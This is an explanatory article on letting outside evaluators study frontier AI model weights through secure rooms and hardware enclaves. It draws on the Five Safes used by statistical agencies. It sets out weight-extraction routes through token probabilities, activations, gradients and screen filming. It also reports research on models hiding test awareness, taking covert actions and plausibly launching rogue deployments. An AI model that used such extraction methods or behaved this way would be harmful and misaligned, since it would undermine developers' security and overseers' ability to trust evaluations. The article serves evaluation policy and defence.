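# Secure enclaves for outside access to AI model weights

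## Model weights, outside researchers and two kinds of enclave

A large AI model is stored as a file of numbers, called weights, that determine nearly everything the model can do. The company that trains the model (the developer) produces them by running a training program over an enormous quantity of text and other data. Most leading developers keep the weights on their own machines and let the public send in text and get text back. Outsiders who want to know whether such a model is dangerous sometimes need more access than that. Since about 2020, researchers have been designing places where an outsider can work on secret material without being able to carry it off. People call these places enclaves, but they use the word for two quite different things.

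### What a copy gives its holder

Training a model costs far more than running it. RAND (2024), an American research organisation, cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Someone who obtains the finished weights avoids that cost, and RAND lists only two other things they need. The first is computing power to run the model, which RAND priced at under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is about three quarters of a word). The second is the architecture, the layout the weights fit into, which they may be able to work out from the structure of the weights. Nobody then monitors what the model does. The holder can also retrain it to remove its safeguards, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes is much easier with the weights.

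Developers also cannot recall copies of a model's weights. In February 2023 Meta offered its LLaMA model, including the weights, to researchers it approved case by case. Then, as CyberScoop reported, someone posted a download link on the message board 4chan, and copies spread across the internet. Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley (2023) wrote to Mark Zuckerberg that June to ask, among other things, whether Meta had considered letting researchers use the model through an interface or in a restricted "sandbox" on Meta's side. Websites can take such files down, but anyone who kept a copy can post it again. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) notes that a developer can decide to open a closed model later but can never reverse that decision.

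The *International AI Safety Report* identified no publicly confirmed theft of model weights as of December 2025. The best-documented loss, the LLaMA leak, followed from a decision to give copies to vetted researchers, so it is reasonable for a developer to refuse to do that again.

A file of a trillion weights (also called parameters) at one byte each takes up about 1 terabyte (TB), a convenient standard size for a frontier model. Kimi K2, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2025, is very close to that size. vLLM's guide to running the model, *moonshotai/Kimi-K2-Instruct*, lists a trillion parameters in an eight-bit format, and the programmer Simon Willison (2025), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K2-Instruct*, put the whole repository at 958.52 GB. Other models use more or fewer bits per weight. Users discussing the later Kimi K3 on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, put its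 file at 1.54 TB with four bits per weight, which implies roughly three trillion weights.

A terabyte of model weights fits on a portable drive but is awkward to smuggle out over a network, since the transfer takes more than two hours at one gigabit per second. RAND counts the size of the weights as a help to the defender. A developer's other secrets are not so bulky. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) warns that some design know-how can leak through a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen. A system that reliably stops large transfers may do nothing to prevent such leaks.

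### Bringing the researcher to the weights

An evaluator, meaning any person or organization outside the developer that tests or studies the model, can have three broad kinds of access. With black-box access, the evaluator sends inputs and sees only the outputs. Grey-box access lets the evaluator see or change some of the internals, such as the activations, which are the intermediate numbers the model computes while it processes text. White-box access lets the evaluator see and change everything, including the weights.

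Most outside evaluators get only black-box access. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) found that they often cannot examine any of a model's internals and have days rather than weeks to work. Apollo Research and the British government's AI institute (UK AISI) had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Developers have reason to be cautious. An auditor with a copy of the weights already has the system, and *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) observes that stronger access brings an auditor closer to being able to reproduce a system from scratch.

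*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes a way round this called "de facto white-box" access. The evaluator can run any process on the model indirectly but cannot copy its weights. In the paper's comparison of testing techniques, this arrangement permits everything else that full white-box access does, from studying the model's inner mechanisms to retraining it.

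So the weights stay where they are. The researcher might travel to a room at the developer's offices, log in to a remote desktop, or send a program that runs beside the model and returns a result. In the last arrangement, the researcher can write and debug the program on a mock model, a harmless stand-in with the same interface as the real one.

The comparison by Casper and colleagues is a little generous, as they partly acknowledge, because some results can reveal the weights even if nobody copies the file. In their example, a patient evaluator who sees the product of the weights and their input activations may be able to reconstruct the parameters. They say that designing an interface that is comprehensive, flexible and secure at the same time is an open area of research.

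### Two things called an enclave

A secure research environment protects secret material by restricting the researcher. It is a room or remote desktop where approved people work under rules, with checks on what leaves. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) uses the term "clean rooms" for much the same thing. Other industries have long used similar arrangements. Casper and colleagues point to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which employs over 300 inspectors to visit nuclear facilities, and Charnock and colleagues list the usual measures on such visits: escorts, personnel screening and bans on wireless connections.

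A hardware enclave, also called a trusted execution environment (TEE), is a protected area of a processor. The processor encrypts the memory inside this area so that even the machine's own operating system cannot read it (*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*, 2026). Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, compare it to a small, shielded computer inside a computer. The enclave restricts the host, meaning whoever owns or operates the machines that run the work.

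*Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways a dishonest host can cheat. It can read whatever passes through its computers, or it can secretly run a different program and send back false results. Encryption protects against the spying. To guard against the substitution, the chip offers attestation, a signed report stating which software was loaded in the enclave.

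Suppose a researcher studies a model in a guarded room with no phone, no internet and evening bag searches, while the model runs on ordinary servers rented from a cloud company. These controls don't stop an administrator at the cloud company from copying the weights out of the server's memory. The researcher also has no way to tell whether the model is the one the developer sells to the public.

A researcher could still get the same model's weights out of a hardware enclave if the software loaded with it included a program that returns any file on request. The chip would keep the host out and correctly report which program it loaded, but that program would still send the weights. Trask and colleagues give a milder version of this failure, in which somebody leaves a remote login service running inside the enclave and an administrator uses it to change the code after the signed report has gone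 out. Attestation only identifies the software, so people have to decide beforehand whether it is safe.

The two kinds of enclave work well together. The developer sends encrypted weights into a hardware enclave, where the host cannot read them. The software inside accepts experiments and returns only permitted results. The researcher works from a locked-down desktop, and a reviewer checks its output. Some of the rules on the researcher can be built into the software that the chip reports on, so the developer can confirm them before sending any weights.

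### Four parties, each with something to hide

The chip brings in a fourth party besides the developer, the evaluator and the host, namely the company that made it.

| Party | Wants to hide | Could take or fake |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Weights, architecture, training methods, details of safeguards | Test questions that reach its servers; it could also have evaluators test one version of the model and sell another |
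| Evaluator | Test questions and scoring methods | The weights, or enough about the internals to help a rival |
| Host | Its own systems and its other customers' data | Anything in unprotected memory, from either side; it could also return false results |
| Chip maker | The secret numbers inside each chip, the keys that vouch for them, the code of the lowest-level firmware | With the host's help, whatever the enclave protects |

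According to Trask and colleagues, the host and the chip maker would have to collude to defeat a sound enclave, unless the chip's secrets leak or the software has a vulnerability. This is reasonably reassuring when the two are separate companies, but sometimes one company is both. Schnabl and colleagues, for example, built their prototype on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, where Amazon supplies both the cloud and the protective hardware. The developer can also be the host, which doesn't endanger the weights but should concern an evaluator that wants to keep its own secrets from the developer.

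Evaluators also have secrets, which people tend to forget when discussing access. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) define the problem formally in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*. Let P_M be the information the model's owner wants to hide and R_E the information the evaluator needs from the owner. Let P_E be the information the evaluator wants to hide and R_M the information the owner needs from the evaluator. A mutual privacy problem exists when P_M ∩ R_E and P_E ∩ R_M are both non-empty. The first overlap includes the weights and activations. The second includes the information the owner needs to be sure that the evaluator is keeping to the agreed bounds. The obvious way to get that assurance is to watch the evaluator work, but this reveals the evaluator's questions.

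There are three reasons to hide test questions from a model's developer. First, a model trained on the questions can score well without having the ability they are meant to measure. This happens by accident as well as on purpose. Trask and colleagues cite a 2024 study that found strong evidence of leaked test data in about half of 31 models. Second, some questions, such as those about cyberattacks, may contain hazardous or classified knowledge. Third, a developer who knows the scoring method can raise the score without improving anything else. Bucknall and colleagues cite the Volkswagen scandal, in which software in the cars used steering position, speed, engine running time and air pressure to detect an official emissions test, and let the emission controls underperform the rest of the time. An AI developer would not need such software, since it usually knows when a test is under way and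 controls the system throughout.

An evaluator cannot easily check a developer's promise not to log the questions. To avoid that risk, the team that runs ARC-AGI, a reasoning test, used a "semi-private" set of questions when it tested OpenAI's o3 through the company's interface, and held back the fully private set.

After an early outside audit of one of its models, however, Anthropic concluded that it could have helped the auditors find more if it had known more about their approach. Bucknall and colleagues reply that evaluators could get much of that benefit from deeper access or better information, though they would have to rediscover some things the developer already knew. That seems right, but it depends on developers granting the deeper access they have mostly withheld.

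In a double-blind evaluation, the evaluator cannot see the weights and the developer cannot see the questions. A hardware enclave does not provide this by itself, because it protects its users from the host, and here two users also need protection from each other. Trask and colleagues explain how to add that protection with an old puzzle about two millionaires who want to know which of them is richer without revealing their bank balances. The millionaires agree on a short public program that takes in two numbers, outputs which is larger and erases everything. One of them starts it in an enclave, both check the signed report to make sure that only this program is running, and only then do they send their numbers. The basic design for a double-blind evaluation is the same, with a set of weights and a list of test questions in place of the balances, although real model code is far longer and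 often secret too.

### From structured transparency to the first pilots

The general theory is older than its application to AI. *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (Trask, Bluemke and colleagues, 2020) is mainly about personal data such as medical records and energy use. It defines structured transparency as arrangements that allow the uses of information people have agreed on and prevent the others. Once you share information, only legal or social punishment limits what the recipient can do with it. The paper calls this the "copy problem" and treats it as the main obstacle, and LLaMA is a very clear example of it.

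They divided the task into five parts and illustrated them with a posted letter. The envelope provides input privacy by keeping the postal service from reading the contents. Output privacy means the recipient cannot deduce things the writer chose to leave out. The signature provides input verification by showing who wrote the letter, and the wax seal provides output verification by showing that nobody tampered with it on the way. Flow governance concerns who has the power to change the arrangement. Their example is a safe whose combination only the recipient knows.

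The 2020 paper describes secure enclaves as one of many tools for input privacy. In a model evaluation, input privacy means that the host processes weights and questions it cannot read. Attestation helps with verification. Output privacy, which here means that nobody can rebuild the weights from the results, needs other tools, such as the checks used in a secure research environment. The paper concedes that technology can never truly solve the copy problem and can only reduce the harm.

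Four years later OpenMined, a privacy-technology group to which several of those authors belonged, tried the idea on an AI model. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes a 2024 pilot with UK AISI and Anthropic that used the public model GPT-2 and five rows of test data as stand-ins for real secrets. The *Double Blind Evals* pilots of 2026 used Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and unpublished test questions, which were real secrets. All of these pilots put questions to a model and collected its answers, which black-box access already allows. In 2026 the enclave added to this by keeping the questions secret from the developer.

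## What outside researchers need to do with the weights, and what each operation exposes

Black-box access is enough for some purposes. An evaluator can test whether a model can write working malware by asking it to write some. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* treats black-box access as the necessary minimum for an audit. This access works on any model regardless of design, carries less risk than deeper access, and shows how the system would behave in practice.

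That last advantage depends on the model behaving the same in tests as elsewhere. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), written with the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), argues that evaluators can no longer assume this. Recent models can often tell a test from real use, which is called evaluation awareness. A model that can also deceive might behave well in the test and badly after release. The two groups conclude that outsiders need to see and change what happens inside the model.

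Casper and colleagues raised older objections to black-box testing, which would apply even to a model that never noticed it was being tested. Nobody can try more than a tiny fraction of the possible inputs, so these tests can reveal faults but cannot rule them out. The evaluator's choice of questions biases the result. An outsider also cannot test the model separately from the filters around it.

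### Token probabilities and raw reasoning

A language model writes by giving every token in its vocabulary a probability and then picking one of the more likely tokens. If it would give a particular dangerous answer one time in a thousand, an evaluator who sees only the chosen text needs thousands of runs to measure that rate, while one who sees the probabilities can calculate it from a single pass.

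An attacker can also use the scores to learn the model's width, h. In its last step, the model multiplies an internal list of h numbers by a fixed matrix to produce a score for each token. The resulting lists of scores can therefore vary in only h independent directions, however many prompts the attacker sends. The attacker collects more than h lists and counts the independent directions. Charnock and colleagues cite a 2024 attack by Nicholas Carlini and others that recovers both the width and the matrix, which is the model's final layer. For a model with a width of 8,000 and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, that layer would hold 800 million numbers, less than 0.1% of the total if the model has a trillion weights.

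The raw chain of thought is the text a model writes before it answers. It helps an evaluator tell whether a model can't do something or is declining to, and it sometimes mentions the test. OpenAI has published a model's raw reasoning about what to tell a board "to maximize final reward". The main danger in releasing such text is that a rival could train its own model to imitate it.

An evaluator who can edit the reasoning can also test whether it affects behaviour. Apollo Research did this with OpenAI's o3, measuring how often the model took covert actions. Apollo reports that the rate rose from 13.2% to 24.2% when the team removed reasoning about being tested, and fell from 24.5% to 18.6% when the team inserted it. Both changes were in the expected direction, which is good evidence that the reasoning affected the behaviour. But the experiment needed only editable text, which a developer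 could provide through an ordinary interface. It is therefore a strong argument for letting evaluators see and alter the chain of thought, and a weaker one for giving them access to activations or weights.

### Recording activations

The stronger reason to look inside a model is to find information it does not write down. Casper and colleagues give the example of a model that might tailor its answers to a user's politics. A black-box tester can only collect answers and look for flattery. A tester with access to the activations can train a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict from them whether the user is conservative or liberal. If no probe can do this, that is better evidence than the answers alone that the model will not pander, though they admit that such methods are imperfect.

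Anthropic looked for unspoken test awareness in Claude Mythos Preview and described the results in the model's system card, the safety report that accompanies a release. It removed scenarios that told the model about a test, then used a tool to translate the model's activations into sentences just before each reply in the remaining simulated conversations. The model showed test awareness in 7.6% of turns: 6.5% in the activations only, 0.8% in the text only, and 0.3% in both. Someone reading only the text would have caught about one in seven of these cases.

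Most turns (83.0%) showed no awareness and the rest were ambiguous. The share looks larger when counted by conversation, with nearly 29% containing unspoken awareness at some point. Anthropic checked the tool by running it on about 2,700 turns from its internal use of Claude Code, and found signs of test awareness in only seven. That's reassuring, although everyday programming is an easier test than scenarios about shutdown or suicide. The results of a separate probe matched the translation tool's only weakly, so 6.5% is a rough estimate.

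Activations can reveal much more about a model's weights than token probabilities can. Many steps in a model multiply a list of d numbers, x, by a matrix of weights W to give y = Wx. If d recorded inputs form the columns of a square matrix X, and the matching outputs form the columns of Y, then Y = WX. If the inputs are linearly independent, W = YX⁻¹. When d is 8,000, 8,000 suitable input-output pairs would be enough in principle to recover W. Each token the model processes produces one pair, and a single long document can contain that many tokens.

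Recovering weights from activations requires precise values for both the inputs and outputs of the same step in the model. An interface that returns activations from only one point exposes far less, and one that returns only a probe's yes-or-no result exposes even less. The exposure therefore depends heavily on the limits on what researchers can export.

### Steering

A probe can detect test awareness without showing whether it affects the model's behaviour. To check, a researcher can suppress the awareness and see what changes. Anthropic recorded activations on prompts in which an agent recognises a test and on matched prompts in which it does not. It subtracted one set from the other to get a vector that it could suppress while the model ran. It made similar vectors for being monitored and for behaving differently when watched, and used random vectors as a control.

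Suppressing these vectors in an early version of Mythos Preview moderately increased misbehaviour, mainly cooperation with human misuse. Deception barely changed, and no transcript scored above 4 out of 10 for it. Even with its test awareness suppressed, the model misbehaved less than unsteered Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

In the Mythos findings, Anthropic saw no obvious difference in alignment scores on the scenarios that produced the most unspoken test awareness. This doesn't support Apollo Research's position that evaluators should assume test awareness is always present and materially affects every black-box result. But finding out that the effect was modest required internal access, and the developer did the measuring itself.

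Building new steering vectors requires a researcher to record activations, so it carries the same exposure. Apollo Research suggests a safer option when the developer already has its own vectors. The developer would offer a "steerable endpoint", an interface that applies the vectors and returns text. This would reveal very little about the weights, but the evaluator would have to trust the developer's choice of vectors. Steering can also weaken a model's refusals, making some of its answers hazardous in themselves.

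### Gradients and retraining

A gradient measures how the output would change if each input or weight changed slightly. Researchers can use gradients to test how badly the model fails in the worst case, when someone searches efficiently for its weak points. A program can use them to work out which words to swap, and it often arrives at strings of gibberish that no human tester would try. Without gradients, an attacker has to guess which words to swap or estimate the gradients from many queries. Researchers can also attack the activations directly, which Casper and colleagues expect to help with backdoors and deception that are hard to trigger through text.

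In the simplest possible model, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds the results, the gradient with respect to the inputs is the list of weights, so a single gradient query reveals the whole model. Large models are much harder to reconstruct. A 2018 attack that Charnock and colleagues cite recovers a two-layer network, while a frontier model has dozens of layers. Theft of the attack strings that evaluators develop is a more immediate worry. Casper and colleagues note that some of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 came from strings developed on open models. Strings developed on the model behind a public product should work at least as well against that product, which makes the evaluator's notes worth stealing.

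Fine-tuning means training the finished model further on new examples. Evaluators use it to find abilities that safety training has hidden, and to learn which of them a thief or a paying customer could restore. Casper and colleagues cite several studies in which fine-tuning on a small number of harmful examples almost entirely undid a model's safety measures.

Evaluators can fine-tune a model without seeing its weights, as OpenAI's customers did with GPT-3.5 through an interface. Fine-tuning produces a less restrained model and a recipe for making one. It may also expose the developer's methods, because evaluators work much faster if they have the training code and the settings that the developer spent weeks or months choosing. A more demanding form lets the evaluator write the loss function, the formula that training tries to minimise. The evaluator's code then helps determine how the weights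 change, and someone has to check what else it does.

### Whether anyone needs a copy

The last step is to give researchers a copy of the weights. This makes no new test possible, because the "de facto white-box" access that Casper and colleagues propose already allows every attack, probe and fine-tuning run. Evaluators need to run programs that can access the weights, but they rarely need their own copy.

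A researcher with a copy of the weights can try an unplanned experiment without asking permission, and can repeat an old one after the developer has withdrawn the model. The designers of an interface have to anticipate what researchers will want. Casper and colleagues expect a secure room at the developer's offices to be more flexible and efficient than an interface.

They also point out that sharing a small subset of the weights is unlikely to pose much risk, but some results can reveal weights. They therefore want a process in which a developer can object to a particular request and have someone adjudicate. This seems more useful than a fixed list of forbidden operations, since the same operation can be harmless or revealing depending on its output.

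### Access levels and risk ratings

Charnock and colleagues sort access into three levels, each of which includes everything in the one before. They match these levels to three standards in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Text in and out, raw chain of thought, versions from during training or without safety training, filters on or off | System prompt, topics in the training data, safety measures | At least 20 business days |
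| AL2 | Token probabilities, choice of sampling method, fine-tuning on the evaluator's data, responses from filters | Methods of internal tests, settings used when the model runs | At least 20 business days |
| AL3 | Full activations, gradients and scores, fine-tuning with the evaluator's loss function, full access to filters | Full internal test reports, detailed make-up of training data | More than 20 business days |

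They consider AL2 clearly within developers' reach and AL3 experimental. They describe observing activations as grey-box access, but AL2 does not include it, so an evaluator who wants only to run a probe would have to ask for AL3, which also brings gradients and custom training. A level in between would be useful, since the main reason to want activations is to detect hidden test awareness.

*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) rates the risks at each depth of access. The three wrote it for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, after three online workshops in late 2025. They drew on 39 experts, including some from frontier developers. Google, which has its own weights to protect, supported the project.

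Their Access–Risk Matrix compares types of access with types of harm. "High" means that an attack would be significantly harder without that access. "Medium" means that the access helps but isn't the main route, and "low" means that it contributes only indirectly. These are some of the ratings:

| Type of access | Theft of the model | Tampering | Bypassing safeguards | Use for real-world harm | Accidental exposure |
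|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queries and outputs | Medium | Not applicable | High | Medium | Low |
| Reading internals | High | Not applicable | Medium | Medium | High |
| Changing internals | Medium | High | High | High | Medium |
| Computing infrastructure | Medium | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |

Hurel and colleagues conclude that write access, the ability to change a model's internals, is the riskiest type overall. They rate the risk of theft from even plain queries as medium, because a rival can train a copy of the model on the answers. They call the ratings indicative and expect to revise them.

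The high theft rating for reading internals covers both reading activations and reading weights, and the main danger listed is someone copying the weights directly. An environment that releases some activations but never the weight file prevents direct copying, but it doesn't rule out the slower route of reconstructing the weights. The rating is therefore a good argument against handing over weights, but a developer can learn much less from it about the risk of allowing a probe.

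Tampering matters most if the altered model is later used to serve customers. A researcher who fine-tunes a temporary copy inside an enclave can't affect the public if the host deletes it afterwards, but the copy could still do harm if it escaped or the researcher misused it. Hurel and colleagues' countermeasures include hardware enclaves, environments that permit no exports, and fine-tuning in a sandbox.

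### Who has had internal access

Charnock and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that outside evaluators had not piloted white-box access on any closed model. Evaluators had plenty of other access by then. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) lists nine outside testers for one developer, covering subjects from biological weapons to deception. The longest continuous access any of them had before release lasted two to three weeks.

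Government bodies had more access to the safeguards than to the models' internals. OpenAI and Anthropic gave the UK and US institutes several versions of their safety filters, along with the filters' scores, details of their design and known vulnerabilities. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes tests of three Anthropic models, including an unreleased snapshot of Opus 4.5. The tests studied how the models behaved in simulated scenarios where they worked as research assistants at an AI company.

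In early 2026 METR, an American evaluation group, got access to internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) says each company provided its most capable internal models with their raw chains of thought, and non-public information about how it used and monitored them. According to its *Progress Report* (2026), METR concluded that the companies' AI agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run without human knowledge. The raw reasoning and company information helped METR considerably in reaching this serious finding.

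Developers gave all this access voluntarily, and they can withhold it. In September 2026 Anthropic declined to let UK AISI test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release, according to *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026), which is based on a Financial Times story.

The same month, the heads of several frontier companies promised outsiders much deeper access. They would host embedded evaluators, who work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months there, under "scoped rules of access", studying whether models try to subvert their own training and oversight. OpenAI has agreed to let Apollo publicly explain the conditions and limits of the work.

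*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged. One of the four assessors, Goodfire, specialises in interpreting models' internals, which suggests that at least some of the work will go beyond reading text.

Embedding assessors at the developer is another way to keep weights from leaving. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* argues that it allows deeper assessments under stronger security controls. It suits investigations of the company's own practices particularly well, but is less suitable for tests with secret questions, since the developer hosts the assessors and might see the questions.

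## Secure rooms for confidential data and source code, and the Five Safes

Statistical agencies have long let outsiders study confidential data without taking it away. They hold tax returns, school records and company accounts that researchers want to analyse, but they have promised confidentiality to the people and firms in them. Britain's Office for National Statistics (ONS) has run its Secure Research Service since 2004. ADR UK, a partnership that helps fund the service, reports in *Office for National Statistics (ONS)* (2025) that there are over 6,000 accredited researchers, with about 1,900 working at any one time. In July 2026 ONS counted 868 current projects, and 254 had started in the previous twelve months. The service offered its researchers 149 datasets.

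### One researcher's route through the British service

Suppose an economist at a British university wants to know how schooling affects later earnings. The economist first trains in handling confidential data and applies for accreditation. The UK Statistics Authority's *Public Registers* list every accredited researcher and project.

The project needs its own approval. The economist explains its aims and methods and lists the datasets it requires. Reviewers check whether the work is feasible and ethical, the departments that own the data may have to agree, and the UK Statistics Authority gives the final accreditation. ONS reports that approval took an average of 56 working days in the year to September 2026, including the time researchers spent answering queries. It took another 33 days on average to make the data available, so the economist would wait about four months in total before running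 any code.

ONS has three levels of access, and the strictest dataset in the project determines where the economist may work. At the first level, the economist must go to a safe room at an ONS office or to a SafePod, a small secure room usually at a university. The second level also allows work from the employer's office, and the third from home, if the employer has the right agreement with ONS. Nobody may log in from abroad, and researchers may use a phone only to receive a login code.

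ONS removes names and other direct identifiers before the economist sees the records. The economist can then analyse them freely within the approved project, but can't take out a table until staff have checked that it doesn't identify anyone. ONS used to have three levels of clearance, with stricter checks for wider uses. ADR UK's *New process at the ONS aims to speed up output clearance* describes the single level that replaced them, which lets researchers keep a cleared output indefinitely.

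ONS allows machine learning if it produces ordinary outputs such as tables, charts or code, but researchers cannot export the trained model. Trained models can memorise parts of their training data, and a person cannot check a file of weights by reading it as they would a table.

### The American centres

The United States has a similar network, the Federal Statistical Research Data Centers. These are locked laboratories, mostly at universities and Federal Reserve Banks. The Census Bureau's *Federal Statistical Research Data Centers* counted 37 in February 2026. Census data files are stored on servers in Bowie, Maryland, rather than in the laboratories, according to the Bureau's *FSRDC Researcher Experience and Resources*. Researchers use "thin clients", computers that display what the server sends and return only keystrokes and mouse movements.

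Getting access takes longer in the United States than in Britain. The Census Bureau's *Restricted-Use Data Application Process* allows up to twelve weeks for the bureau's own review of a project. The researcher then submits fingerprints, undergoes a background investigation and attends an interview. These steps take at least another three to four months. Applicants must have lived in the United States for three of the last five years. New researchers have to start in the laboratory, though some can work from home once they have experience.

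The Census Bureau's *Researcher Handbook* (2026) sets out the rules for working in the laboratory. Researchers cannot use the internet or take out handwritten notes. They may not discuss uncleared results outside the laboratory, even with someone on the same project. Disclosing confidential information can bring a fine of up to $250,000 and five years in prison, and the duty of secrecy lasts for life. Researchers should allow at least six weeks for clearance of a typical set of results. Staff keep a running total of what each project releases, so researchers can't avoid the extra review for large requests by splitting them into small ones.

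Physical rooms also affect who does the research. America's DataHub's *Expanding Equitable Access to Restricted-Use Data through Federal Statistical Research Data Centers* (2023) describes the centres' users as mostly staff and graduate students of major research universities that host a centre or are near one. Nagaraj and Tranchero's *How Does Data Access Shape Science?* found that the gradual expansion of the network of centres increased the use of confidential data and helped economists publish more policy-relevant work in leading journals. The rooms are evidently usable enough for good research, at least for people who live near one.

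Access still depends on the agencies. Researchers submitted 317 applications in 2025 through the portal shared by sixteen statistical agencies, according to the *Standard Application Process Annual Report for 2025* (2026) from NCSES, the government's centre for science and engineering statistics. Reviews involving a single agency averaged 53 days, but four agencies paused their reviews, postponed their application windows or withdrew datasets from the catalogue.

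### The Five Safes

In 2003, ONS staff explained their new data laboratory to the board by dividing the problem into separate questions. Other agencies adopted the scheme, now called the Five Safes. *Five Safes* (Desai, Ritchie and Welpton, 2016) is a full account devoted to it.

| Part | Question | What answers it in the economist's case |
|---|---|---|
| Safe projects | Is this an appropriate use of the data? | Ethical, legal and feasibility review |
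| Safe people | Will the researchers use the data properly? | Training and accreditation |
| Safe settings | Does the place of work limit unauthorised use? | Safe room, SafePod or approved connection |
| Safe data | Could someone identify a person from the data themselves? | Removal of direct identifiers |
| Safe outputs | Could the results identify anyone? | Clearance by staff |

In the Five Safes, "safe" is a matter of degree. Removing names from a dataset makes it safer, but a 109-year-old man in Brussels would still be easy to identify.

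Desai and colleagues want an agency to consider each question separately and then judge the answers together. Suppose someone asks whether researchers should be allowed to use a dataset to study disease. The agency should decide whether that purpose is acceptable, assuming everything else is in order, because the security of the facility doesn't affect the ethics of the study. It should assess the facility separately. If it finds that no secure facility exists, the plan as a whole fails, even though the study is still worthwhile.

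Judging the answers together also lets strong controls in one area make up for weak ones in another. An agency could reasonably publish a heavily anonymised file on the internet, where it has no control over people, projects or settings, or let a trained researcher see detailed records in a locked room. Requiring every control to be as strict as possible would prevent a lot of useful research.

Desai and colleagues recommend that an agency choose the project, people and setting first, and then remove only as much detail from the data as the remaining risk requires. The other controls take time and money, but removing detail limits what anyone can learn from the data. Ritchie and Tava, in *‘Five Safes’ or ‘One Plus Four Safes’?*, later argued for putting the project first, because assessing the project means deciding whether the benefit to society justifies the loss of privacy. The other parts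 mostly concern how to carry out that decision.

The framework doesn't define how much safety is enough. Desai and colleagues accept that judgements made with it are subjective and describe it as a structure for discussion. An AI developer could answer all five questions carefully and still set the safety standard too high or too low.

### Asking the five questions about weights

Deciding whether a project is appropriate is harder when the owner of the confidential material has an interest in the outcome. Desai and colleagues include research critical of the data's owner among the awkward cases for an agency. AI evaluators normally do this kind of research, since they look for faults in the developer's product. The Census Bureau requires projects using its data to benefit its own programmes. A developer with the same rule could reject any study it expected to be embarrassing. The British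 arrangement would suit model weights better. Data owners there have a say, but a statistics authority accredits the project against set standards.

Evaluators would also need more freedom to change direction than the Census Bureau gives researchers. The Bureau does not release results that fall outside a project's approved topic, and it allows at most two expansions of scope. An evaluator who finds signs of deception while testing a model for something else shouldn't have to wait months to follow them up.

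Statistical agencies' experience with researchers is encouraging, but only some of it applies to model weights. Desai and colleagues report that the great majority of researchers' breaches are mistakes, followed by shortcuts that people take when they find a rule inconvenient. Desai and colleagues know of no national statistical institute that has prosecuted a researcher for misusing data, and they think the threat of losing access or funding works better than the threat of prison. They also favour training that explains the reasons for the rules, because frustrated researchers look for ways round them.

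Such training would also help AI researchers avoid accidents. But few economists have much to gain from stealing census data, while a frontier model is worth a great deal to a rival company or foreign government, which might bribe or recruit an accredited researcher to copy it. Economists' good record is therefore weak evidence that accreditation would protect weights.

The comparison fails most clearly on the data question. An agency can replace exact ages with age bands, add random noise to the figures or release a sample. A researcher can still learn a lot about a population from a one per cent sample, but can't run a model with one per cent of its weights. The nearest equivalent to making the data less precise is to store each weight with fewer bits. Moonshot's Kimi K3 uses only four bits per weight, so a coarse copy can still be useful to researchers, but it would also be useful to a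 thief. Changes large enough to spoil the model for a thief would probably also alter the behaviour that researchers want to study.

Researchers can't use a mock model, the equivalent of synthetic data in statistics, to find out whether the real one is dangerous. Desai and colleagues treat changes to the data as a final adjustment. Model weights leave very little to adjust, so protection has to come almost entirely from the other four controls.

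Of the Five Safes, safe settings carry over best to model weights. A thin client lets the researcher work on a model without ever receiving the file, and a terabyte is far too much to copy out by hand. But a researcher who can run programs that draw on the screen could display the weights as patterns and film them. A high-definition screen divided into squares of four by four pixels has about 130,000 squares, which can show 16 kilobytes if each is black or white. At ten screens a second, a camera would need about ten weeks of continuous filming to capture a terabyte. Monitoring should catch that, but the risk is still a good reason to ban phones, and a ban is much easier to enforce in a guarded room than in someone's home.

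Outputs are easier to control for model weights than for census data in one respect, because a developer can get real protection by limiting the total size of what leaves. Even a million weights out of a trillion are worthless. The same limit would do almost nothing for a census, where a single row can be a breach and the Census Bureau treats even a particular company's presence in the data as confidential.

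A size limit isn't enough, because precise activations can reveal weights and a design secret may fit in one sentence. Those secrets need checks closer to the ones for personal records. But a leaked record harms the person or firm it describes, while someone who gets the whole weight file has everything the developer was trying to protect. The ONS rule against exporting trained models would also stop researchers from exporting probes, which may be their main result.

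The Five Safes do not cover the researcher's own secrets. An economist usually has no reason to hide an analysis from the agency, and staff at the American centres upload all outside data and log what users do. An evaluator with secret test questions could not accept these arrangements if the developer ran the environment. The framework therefore addresses only the developer's side of the mutual privacy problem that Bucknall and colleagues describe, and the evaluator's secrets need separate protection.

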